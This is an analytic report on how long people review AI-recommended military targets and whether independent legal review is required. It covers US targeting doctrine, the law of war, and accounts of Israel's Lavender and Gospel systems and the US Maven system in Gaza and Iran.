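# Human review time and independent legal review before AI-supported military strikes

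## How is a military strike checked before it is approved?

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and how. A staff proposes targets, specialists check them, and a commander approves or refuses the strikes. The armed forces of the United States, Israel and some other countries now do part of this work with AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions but leave the decision to a person. These systems can propose targets much faster than a staff can, so the people who approve strikes have more to check and may have less time for each one.

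One possible remedy is to give the people who review strikes more time. Another is to require a legal review by a lawyer whom the attacking commander does not control. No public study has directly tested either measure in AI-supported targeting, so any judgement about whether they prevent mistaken strikes and civilian deaths, and what harm the delay does, has to rest on indirect evidence, such as experiments on people checking AI advice and the record of past strikes. That evidence is hard to interpret without knowing how strikes are normally approved.

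### From detection to approval

The United States has published much of its procedure, mainly in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out a six-phase targeting cycle. The commander states objectives and gives guidance. The staff develops and prioritises targets, then works out which weapons or other means could affect them. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. Staffs often run parts of different phases at the same time.

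*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an online feature by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, describes a fictional case. Software that scans satellite images flags twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. At one of them, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go. The case isn't evidence about real strikes, but it can illustrate how such a building would move through the American process.

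Before a building can become a target, analysts open an electronic folder on it and record its function, exact location and place in the enemy's wider system. The Pentagon's manual on developing targets, which Aftergood described in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016), includes a warning in bold type that poor diligence can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

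A target can then go through two checks, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command examine whether the target is what the analysts think it is. In validation, a board or similar body confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. Every target needs validation. Vetting is the only routine second opinion from outside the command, but it is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because the agencies could not review every target. Even if an agency doubts a target, the commander keeps the authority to strike it.

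The staff must also compare the target with the no-strike list, a register of places that forces may not attack without special authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets the rules for the list and divides it into two categories. The more sensitive category covers hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and refugee camps, among others. The second covers homes, markets, parks and civic centres, and would probably include the community centre. The centre can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but normally only the combatant commander, who runs US operations in a region, or that commander's delegate can take it off the list. The list itself contains errors, and the Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for checking it for bad coordinates, duplicate entries and places filed under the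 wrong function.

The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of the harm a strike would do to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. The analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target, and the process stops if nobody has. The analyst then draws a line around the target at a distance that depends on the weapon (the "collateral effects radius") and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can end. If there are some, the analyst moves up a level and repeats the check with tighter limits on the weapon.

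The check has five levels. Level 1 uses a single radius large enough for nearly any conventional weapon in the US inventory. Level 2 assumes a precision-guided weapon, Level 3 a particular warhead and fuse, and Level 4 generally a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. If civilian objects are still inside the radius, or if the target is used by both civilians and fighters, the analyst moves to Level 5 and estimates casualties from population-density tables and any intelligence about people's daily movements. In the first three levels, a "low" rating means that a person standing in the open outside the radius should have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound.

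The radius combines the reach of the warhead's effects with an allowance for error. One part of the allowance is for the weapon's scatter around its aimpoint (CE90), and the other is for uncertainty in the target's location (TLE90). Each part is large enough to cover 90 per cent of cases.

$$TE_{90} = \sqrt{CE_{90}^2 + TLE_{90}^2}$$

With a scatter of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres. The formula estimates how far the bomb will land from the intended target, but not the chance that the analysts are wrong about what the building is.

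Specialists choose the weapon and estimate the damage together, since changing the weapon changes the damage radius. For the community centre, they might propose a smaller warhead, a delayed fuse or an aimpoint at the far end of the building. Each restriction can raise the risk that the attack fails or that the aircrew are harmed. Under the 2015 rules, commands compared the Level 5 casualty figure with a set cutoff and sent anything above it to higher authority. US doctrine dropped that cutoff in 2018, according to Defense Daily, and commands have since moved to a classified successor to the 2015 instruction. Under the 2018 doctrine, the most sensitive cases still go to the Secretary of Defense or the president, and no decision rests on a casualty number alone.

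In a legal review of a strike, a lawyer checks one planned attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement. A weapons review is separate and examines a new weapon before it enters service. The law of war requires attackers to take practicable steps, known as feasible precautions, to verify a target and spare civilians, and the lawyer can ask whether they have done so. In the American system, the staff judge advocate, the legal adviser on the commander's staff, does this review, which covers the choice of targets and the forces assigned to them.

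The commander then approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets, usually after a briefing. The community centre may be one entry on that list. After orders go out, the unit assigned to the strike should confirm again that the target is correctly located and still worth attacking.

### When time is short

All of that describes deliberate targeting, in which a force plans an attack in advance, usually over hours, days or longer. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that a force finds, or that change, too late for the normal cycle, often with only minutes to act. The two differ in timing, so the same building could go through either. In a mixed case, staff prepare a target fully and then wait for it to appear, so much of the checking is complete before they have to act quickly.

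| Check | Deliberate targeting | Dynamic targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Analysts build a folder; outside agencies may vet it | Sensors confirm identity and position, sometimes from the aircraft that will strike |
| No-strike list | A command removes a place from the list before attacking it | Staff still check the list, but may skip formal removal if a place is in military use and the need is urgent, or if troops are under fire from it |
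| Collateral damage estimate | A certified analyst works through up to five levels | An observer, air controller or aircrew may give a spoken estimate, usually without Level 4 |
| Weapon | Specialists compare several options | Staff choose from what is within reach |
| Legal compliance | The staff lawyer reviews targets and assigned forces | Validation covers it, in the same step as weapon choice and approval |
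| Approval | The commander approves a list | Often a subordinate approves one target under guidance written earlier |

Merging the steps of a review matters as much as shortening them. Dynamic targeting has its own six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The fourth step covers validation, legal restrictions, choice of weapon, damage estimate and approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this step can take a long time, and allow staffs to begin it before earlier steps are finished. If one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, it may complete nearly the whole sequence with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

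Formally, the standard of care stays the same and only the level of detail drops, but in 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff classed the spoken damage estimate as a "degraded mode" that could increase risk. They required at least one certified analyst in the approval chain. They required no formal estimate for tank guns, or for aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres.

### What the software does

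According to *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), AI decision-support systems are now used in several phases of the targeting cycle, particularly target development, analysis of weapons and other means, and mission execution. At the detection stage, programs compare satellite images and flag changes, as with the trucks at the community centre. At the identification stage, they translate intercepted messages, match phones to names and look for links between people. The software in the Airwars story scores each resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force, and classes anyone who scores 7 or more as a member until an operator confirms or rejects the rating.

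The American Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, covers more of the cycle. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications in one display. Commanders can use it to list targets by type and rank them by importance, and it proposes which unit should strike and with which munitions. After an attack, it can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. US forces used it in the 2026 campaign against Iran, where by the White House's count they struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

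Israel's Gospel system recommends targets, mainly buildings and other structures, to a human analyst. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it could produce 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had previously produced about 50 a year. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that another system, Lavender, at one point marked some 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must verify each target independently.

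Software can also contribute to the collateral damage estimate, and Dorsey sees a particular danger in this. The law requires a commander to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and a software forecast may replace that judgement. A target proposed by software still goes through the no-strike check, the lawyer's review and the commander's approval. But the people doing these checks may be reading a file that software assembled, in which a guess made at the identification stage can look like an established fact.

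### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is to attack the wrong object or person. For example, the crates at the community centre might hold food. This is probably the most important kind of error, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2015 that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. They gave no figures. If they are right, better blast calculations cannot prevent most of these incidents.

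Outdated information produces a different mistake, in which analysts have the right building but rely on a record of what it used to be. The 2015 rules call for imagery no more than 90 days old for a damage estimate, and a commander may extend that to 180 days if nothing suggests that the surroundings have changed. A building can change a lot in that time. The preliminary US assessment of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, also mentioned old records. Extra review time does little to prevent this mistake unless somebody uses it to look for newer information.

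A staff can also identify the target correctly but underestimate how many civilians are present. Population tables give typical densities, but a particular house may hold three families on the night of a strike. The method also leaves out secondary explosions, so the estimate may be too low if the community centre really is full of munitions. Defense Daily has reported the argument that, if US estimates are systematically too low, recalibrating the process could correct them.

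Finally, the target and the estimate may both be right when the commander approves the strike, but the surroundings may then change, for example if a bus stops outside. The American method does not count passing cars or pedestrians whose presence nobody can reasonably predict. A longer delay between the estimate and the explosion can make this error more likely because it gives people more time to arrive. It helps to check the area again just before releasing the weapon and to be able to call off the strike.

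### Whose time, and whose lawyer

The review window is the time a person has to check a proposed target before approving or rejecting it. A single target can have several. In the Airwars story, algorithms log dozens of visits a day to the community centre, but the analyst has three minutes to decide whether one visitor is an enemy fighter. The analyst skips some of the evidence and passes the file to a command that quickly approves it. In deliberate targeting, imagery analysts, weapons specialists and a lawyer could spend hours on the same file. The window at a final approval screen may be only seconds, as one Israeli intelligence officer described for targets in Gaza. A headquarters could therefore truthfully report days of work on a target that the final approver saw for less than a minute. Figures for review time are hard to interpret unless they specify whose time was counted and which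 check it covered.

The American staff judge advocate serves on the staff of the commander whose targets are under review. Independent legal review means review by someone whose post and career do not depend on the commander who wants the strike. A lawyer at a higher headquarters or in a separate legal service might qualify, depending on who writes that lawyer's appraisals and decides the next posting. The staff judge advocate advises and the commander decides, and an independent lawyer could be just as easy to overrule unless the rules also gave that lawyer a veto.

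## Does the law set a minimum review time or require a lawyer?

No treaty sets a minimum review time or requires a lawyer to approve each strike. The law of war places its duties on the people who plan and order attacks, so the length of a review matters only in judging whether they did enough to check the target and protect civilians. Most of these duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and that more than 170 states have joined. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined, but its central rules on attacks also bind them as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as legally binding.

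### What an attacker must do

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The community centre in the Airwars story would qualify if the enemy stored munitions there, but not merely because unmarked trucks kept visiting it.

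Under Article 52 of the Protocol, if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a home, a school or another normally civilian place for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it is not. This is the closest the treaty comes to a minimum review, because an analyst who runs out of time while still in doubt must treat the building as civilian, however long the review lasted. But the treaty does not define how much doubt triggers the presumption, and an analyst in a hurry may not notice reasons for doubt.

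Article 57, on precautions, begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must then "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop. That duty can fall on a pilot as well as on a headquarters.

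Article 57 does not require each person in the chain to repeat the whole check. A commander who spends one minute on a file may lawfully rely on analysts who spent two days on it, if that reliance is reasonable. Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, applied this test to AI in an interview for *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN, 2026). He said the investigation of the Minab school strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. By that standard, a one-minute approval is easier to defend if the commander knows who verified the target and how, and much harder to defend if the earlier work consisted mainly of unchecked software output.

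Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. The Protocol forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", but gives no ratio. A commander who expects three civilian deaths from a strike on a munitions store has to judge whether the advantage justifies them, which depends on what the munitions are for and whether the enemy can easily replace them. Whether the strike is lawful under this rule depends on the information reasonably available beforehand, rather than on how many people it actually kills.

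For the same reason, the casualty cutoff that American commands once used was not a legal limit. An attack below the cutoff could still be disproportionate if the target had little military value. Software that predicts casualties accurately would still not establish the target's military value.

### Why "feasible" gives no number of minutes

The usual definition of feasible precautions comes from a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps, to which the United States is a party. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites this definition, under which precautions are feasible if they are practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

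A fixed minimum review time would fit this definition badly. If a rocket launcher is about to fire from an orchard, there may be time for only two minutes with a drone camera. If a warehouse has been on a target list for three weeks, staff can spend an hour looking for newer imagery, and a ten-minute check might breach Article 57. A ten-minute minimum would block the first strike and suggest that ten minutes of review was enough for the second.

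In 2000, a committee that had reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described the duty to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute". It thought that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, but that they need some discretion over how to use their resources. It added that a few failures do not necessarily prove that a system is inadequate if its precautions work in a very high percentage of cases. This matters for AI-supported campaigns because a small error rate can produce many mistaken strikes when there are many targets. At 1,000 strikes, a 1 per cent rate of misidentification means ten wrong targets. The committee's approach leaves open whether compliance should be judged by the error rate or by the number of wrong targets.

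Technology also changes what is feasible. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that tools which make more precautions possible can raise the standard an attacker must meet. They discuss a US Defense Department claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. At that rate, an hour's work would take less than two minutes, and a commander with the tool would struggle to argue that there was no time for the check. Shoker and Dorsey also warn that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate. Their legal argument is strongest for tools a force already has, since states have generally not accepted a duty to buy the most advanced equipment.

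### Can an attacker plead a shortage of time that it created?

The dispute over feasibility matters most when an armed force's own choices create the time pressure. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on context, including operational constraints, but argues that a party should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" that it later uses as an excuse. It says that if a force adopts an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification, the lack of time cannot excuse a failure to take feasible precautions.

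The wording of Article 57 gives this view some support. The duty to verify applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, and planners help set the timetable. The duty of constant care covers military operations as a whole, so it arguably applies to how a targeting process is designed and how many strikes it is meant to produce each day. But this view is an interpretation of the treaty. Human Rights Watch supports it with a law review article, not a court judgment, and no international court appears to have decided the point.

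Military lawyers reasonably reply that speed is itself a military consideration, and the definition of "feasible" expressly includes military considerations. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI forces commanders to move faster through the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster has an advantage. In the first hours of a war, for example, an attacker may need to destroy missile launchers before crews can move or fire them, and a slower campaign could get soldiers and civilians killed. Almost every attacker chooses when to attack. If that choice removed the right to plead urgency, an attacker that gained surprise would lose that right when surprise mattered most.

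A fast campaign can still allow a long review of each target. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led US Central Command during the 2025 bombing of Iran, said that the command had built a system able to strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. For 1,000 targets, an hour of review each would take 1,000 working hours a day, or about 84 people on twelve-hour shifts. A large headquarters might be able to provide that many people, and much of the work could be done before the war.

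But that arithmetic also weakens the claim of urgency. If 84 more reviewers would have given each target an hour, a commander who did not assign them has to explain why that was impracticable. Striking 1,000 targets a day is not a sufficient reason by itself, but the commander may have a good one, since trained analysts are scarce and the same people may be needed to protect troops.

On the better reading of the law, whether time pressure justifies a shorter review probably depends on why the particular strike could not wait. A launcher preparing to fire is a reason, and so is a short gap in enemy air defences, even if the attacker chose to start the campaign. A daily strike quota is a very weak reason to rush a strike on a fixed building that would still be there the next morning. On this reading, Human Rights Watch is right about much of a typical list of fixed targets, but its rule is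 too broad if it covers every shortage of time that results from a decision to move fast. Outsiders would find the distinction hard to enforce because usually only the attacker has a record of why it set the timetable.

### Legal advisers under Article 82

Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available, "when necessary", to advise military commanders "at the appropriate level". They advise on how to apply the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on what to teach the armed forces about them.

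Article 82 does not require a lawyer to approve an attack. It requires a state to make legal advisers available, and a commander does not breach it simply by deciding not to consult one. The phrase "at the appropriate level" allows a state to place lawyers at a division or air operations headquarters and none with the battalion or aircrew that carries out the attack. The article does not give the lawyer a veto, require the commander to record or follow the advice, or protect the lawyer's career from the commander, so a state could comply fully without having independent legal review.

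Despite its limits, the treaty could still support an argument for more lawyers in AI-supported targeting. If software increases the number of difficult cases, advisers may become "necessary" more often and at lower levels of command. One lawyer responsible for hundreds of targets a day may not be available in practice. Even then, the treaty would only support a demand for enough lawyers to advise. A state that wants a lawyer's signature on every strike has to impose that rule itself.

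Some states' own procedures already go further than the treaty. The American process, for example, includes a legal check during validation. A commander who skipped it would depart from doctrine but not necessarily break Article 82, and the Pentagon could change the doctrine without amending any treaty.

### Does targeting software need a weapons review?

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This weapons review is required long before anyone proposes a target. Passing it does not establish that a particular strike would be lawful.

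Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. Opponents of including it argue that the software injures nobody, that a person still decides whether to attack, and that under a broad reading a state might have to review every map and radio. Supporters argue that "means or method" must cover something beyond weapons, and that a program that picks the names on a target list can affect who dies more than a new fuse does. The broader view is more convincing for software that nominates or ranks targets than for software that translates intercepted calls.

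Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, support legal review of decision-support systems, but they concede that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems could in principle pass one. They see the problem more in how forces use the systems than in the design or initial assessment. A program that recommends buildings to strike has lawful uses if people check its recommendations properly, but it can contribute to unlawful attacks if a headquarters gives its staff hundreds of recommendations and no time to examine them.

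A weapons review could attach conditions, such as a minimum number of analysts or a ban on using the software for certain targets. These would help only while they matched the system in use. Assaad and Dorsey point out that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and operators later adapted it for targeting. A review of the video tool might not cover its use in targeting. Machine-learning models can also change after deployment, so they suggest that states may need to repeat the review during a system's life.

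### The American rules

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so Articles 36, 57 and 82 do not bind it as treaty law. But the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions and defines them in much the same way. It requires reasonable diligence and lets commanders weigh the risk to the mission and to their own forces. A July 2023 revision strengthened its wording on doubt, requiring decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual sets no minimum time for reaching that conclusion.

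The July 2020 version of Directive 2311.01, the Pentagon's order on its law-of-war programme, requires the department to make qualified legal advisers available at all levels of command while forces plan and carry out operations. This is more specific than Article 82's "appropriate level", but the directive does not require a lawyer to approve each strike, nor does it make the adviser independent of the commander.

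Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the order officials cite most often in debates about AI, and it sets no minimum time for a person to review a target. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It also requires that a weapon complete its attack within a period consistent with the commander's intentions, which limits how long the weapon may operate.

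The directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This is more permissive than a Pentagon official suggested to Lyngaas in saying that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. In many cases, senior officials must approve the weapon and confirm that a legal review of it is complete before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review requirements in cases of urgent military need.

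For decision-support software, the larger gap is the directive's scope, which excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to suggest targets to an operator or to rank targets the operator has selected. The directive would therefore cover a target-suggesting program built into an armed drone, but may not cover the same program running on a computer at headquarters. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, proposes closing that gap by treating the whole chain from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system.

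The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, but no replacement appears to have been published by early December. A Senate committee has also backed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

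### Britain and Israel

Britain is a party to the Protocol, so all three articles bind it. When it ratified in 1998, it declared that it understood "feasible" as the mines treaty does, and that commanders have to decide by assessing the information reasonably available to them at the time. It also stated that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after that assessment. These declarations give a British commander some room to act quickly, but they do not settle whether a self-imposed timetable counts as a circumstance "ruling at the time". Britain may have to answer that question soon, because its forces tested a prototype targeting system called ASGARD in a 2025 exercise in Estonia. According to Human Rights Watch, officials presented the system as able to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

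Israel is not a party to the Protocol, but its Supreme Court has applied customary law to attacks on individuals. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, the court required the army to have well-founded and thoroughly verified information before attacking a civilian it accused of taking a direct part in hostilities. It placed a heavy burden of proof on the army. The judges set no minimum time for verification and did not require a lawyer outside the chain of command to approve the attack, though they did require an independent investigation afterward.

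## How long do people spend reviewing targets proposed with AI?

The best-known figure for review time in AI-supported targeting is 20 seconds. It comes from one Israeli intelligence officer, who described how he checked names that the Lavender system had marked in Gaza. The Israeli military rejects his account. Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published records of how long reviewers spend on each target, so the other evidence consists of anonymous interviews, official descriptions of procedure and counts of targets.

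### The 20-second check

An Israeli intelligence officer identified only as B. told +972 Magazine, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," and said he did dozens a day. He was one of six unnamed officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for the magazine's *Lavender* (2024), all of whom had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said the AI system Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to B., the system's list reached 37,000 people at its peak.

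He spent those seconds checking only whether the target was a man. The armed groups had no female members, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. The check could not catch a civilian man whom Lavender had marked in error. B. said that most of the system's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

The officers said that reviewers checked targets more thoroughly at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right in 90 per cent of cases. After that, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

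B.'s figure covers only one step in the approval of suspected junior militants, and he said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. Many of the 37,000 people the system marked were never attacked. The officers' dates are hard to reconcile. One of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, but the others said that automatic use was approved at about the end of that period. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the claims because none of the officers was named.

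If B. was right about the 20 seconds, a shortage of time doesn't fully explain such short checks. Sixty of them would take 20 minutes, while a twelve-hour shift would allow 12 minutes for each name, although B. may have had other duties. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, suggests that automation bias, fatigue and pressure to produce targets probably all contributed to hurried review. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit to bring more targets, and that on days without enough of them the army attacked people with lower scores.

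### The Israeli military's account

In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) cited its rule on independent verification and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant.

According to a longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's finding. An operational commander decides whether to strike, and someone must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each attack individually. Under these rules, nobody may treat a person as a target only because their name is in Lavender. The statement gives no review times.

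Both accounts describe further steps after the analyst's check, but they conflict over whether the army allowed officers to skip the independent examination. A description of the rules cannot establish what officers did in October 2023.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) partly agree with the military. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, their study of US Army cadets at West Point, they call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They say the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation.

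The Post's reporting only partly supports +972's. It describes a targeting centre where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock, and where vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Even three minutes is nine times B.'s figure. But the Post also reports that Israel reduced the evidence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only check required was that the target was male, as B. had described. Most of the Post's interviewees were also anonymous, and some may have spoken to +972 as well, so the two investigations may not be independent.

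Kahn and colleagues are right that the confidence level matters, but it is a separate choice from the length of the review. A commander who lowers the score at which someone becomes a target gets more names, and probably a larger share of wrong ones, but can still give reviewers either five hours or 20 seconds for each name. If the 90 per cent accuracy rate had held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. The true number could be higher, because the rate came from a sample and the army changed the threshold from day to day.

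Some officers probably spent only seconds checking each suspected junior militant early in the war, while many other targets probably received much longer reviews. Nobody outside the Israeli military can say how many targets fell into each group.

Senior commanders may also not have known which findings came from software. A former senior official told the Post that intelligence reports did not distinguish findings by human analysts from software predictions. A commander reading such a report could not easily tell which targets needed further checking.

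The later check on civilian harm could also be quick. One soldier told the Post about a unit that had to estimate how many people remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The unit counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and compared the count with the district's normal population. If the software put a building's occupancy at 25 per cent or less, it showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and people whose phone batteries were flat. The soldier said calling residents would have been more accurate but taken far longer.

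### What target counts can show

There is much better data on how many targets the US struck in its campaign against Iran, but no public testimony as specific as B.'s about the time spent on each one. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before the system existed.

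The other widely quoted figure comes from a lawsuit over a Mississippi power plant that supplies data centres running Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The US government wanted the court to dismiss the case. In a sworn statement, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that with Maven's help American forces had used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in the first four days, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. He called this a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Stanley was arguing that the military needed Grok, so he had much more reason to stress speed than to discuss review.

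| Campaign and period | Targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 11 days in 2021 | 450, using data science | About 40 |
| Gaza, 7 October to 2 November 2023 | 12,000, with help from Gospel | About 450 |
| Iran, first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Iran, first 96 hours | 2,000, in Stanley's statement | 500 |
| Iran, first ten days | About 6,000 | About 600 |
| Iran, 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

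The two Gaza figures come from Israeli military statements that the Post cites. The ten-day figure for Iran comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, in the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). These counts may not all measure the same thing. Stanley may have meant only the strikes that Maven supported. If he meant every American strike, the pace dropped by about two-thirds after the first day and then roughly doubled.

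None of these averages measures the total time spent on a target, mainly because much of the work can happen before a war. For Israel's pre-war target bank, analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. A strike on one of those targets in the first week of the war may have followed months of review. The bank then ran low and Israel used Gospel to refill it, so two strikes on the same afternoon could have had very different review histories.

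The same is probably true of Iran. Manson said that planners had already chosen some of the targets, while others were moving or had not been identified in advance. No public source gives the proportions. An air base could have been in an American target folder for years, but a mobile launcher might have appeared an hour before the strike. The outdated records in the Minab case suggest that older target files are not necessarily safer.

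Counts of strikes also leave out the proposals that reviewers rejected. A staff that approved 1,000 targets after rejecting 4,000 reviewed five times as many proposals as one that approved the first 1,000 it saw.

A much faster process can still involve just as much scrutiny. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that staff used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, a job that took 100 minutes included three minutes of analysis. Software that did all the gathering could cut the job to three minutes without shortening the analysis. The 97 minutes saved could also be spent on more careful analysis, if commanders did not use them to process more targets.

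There is some evidence that people check less as the pace rises. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) about an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. This is one person's experience, and the account doesn't say how long he spent on each target. GZERO also reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 afterwards. The 5,000 figure is a measure of capacity, far above the average number of targets that US forces struck each day in Iran.

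### How many minutes could each target get?

For anyone who knows the size of the staff, a simple formula gives the average time available:

$$\text{minutes per target} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{hours worked} \times 60}{\text{targets}}$$

If ten reviewers each worked a twelve-hour shift and had 1,000 targets to check between them that day, they would have 7,200 minutes in total, or 7.2 minutes per target. The staffing is illustrative, because the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran.

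| Reviewers on 12-hour shifts | Minutes per target at 1,000 a day | Minutes per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 36 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 72 | 14.4 |

The result is the maximum average review time, because it assumes that reviewers take no breaks, attend no meetings and reject no proposals. If they rejected one proposal in five, the ten reviewers would have to check 1,250 to approve 1,000, and they would have less than six minutes for each.

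Preparation before the war changes the result much more. If 800 of the 1,000 targets already had complete files, reviewers might spend two minutes checking each of those for recent changes. That would leave 28 minutes for each of the 200 new targets. A headquarters could do this only if it knew which files were sound.

The formula also applies to each job separately. A single lawyer or commander who had to check all 1,000 targets in a twelve-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each. Hiring 50 more analysts would improve the files but would not give the lawyer more time per target. To lengthen the legal review, the headquarters would need more lawyers or fewer targets, or it would have to send the lawyers only the difficult cases.

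Applying the formula to Gaza helps in judging the dispute over the 20 seconds. If the 300 soldiers at the targeting centre worked twelve-hour shifts, they had 3,600 working hours a day. A five-hour review of each of the 37,000 people on the Lavender list would have taken the whole staff about 51 days. One officer told +972 that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, and he was right if that meant five hours on each. But a three-minute review of each person would have taken about half a day, or five days if only 30 of the soldiers were free to do it. The army had time to spend much more than 20 seconds on each name, though probably not to investigate each one as it had before the war.

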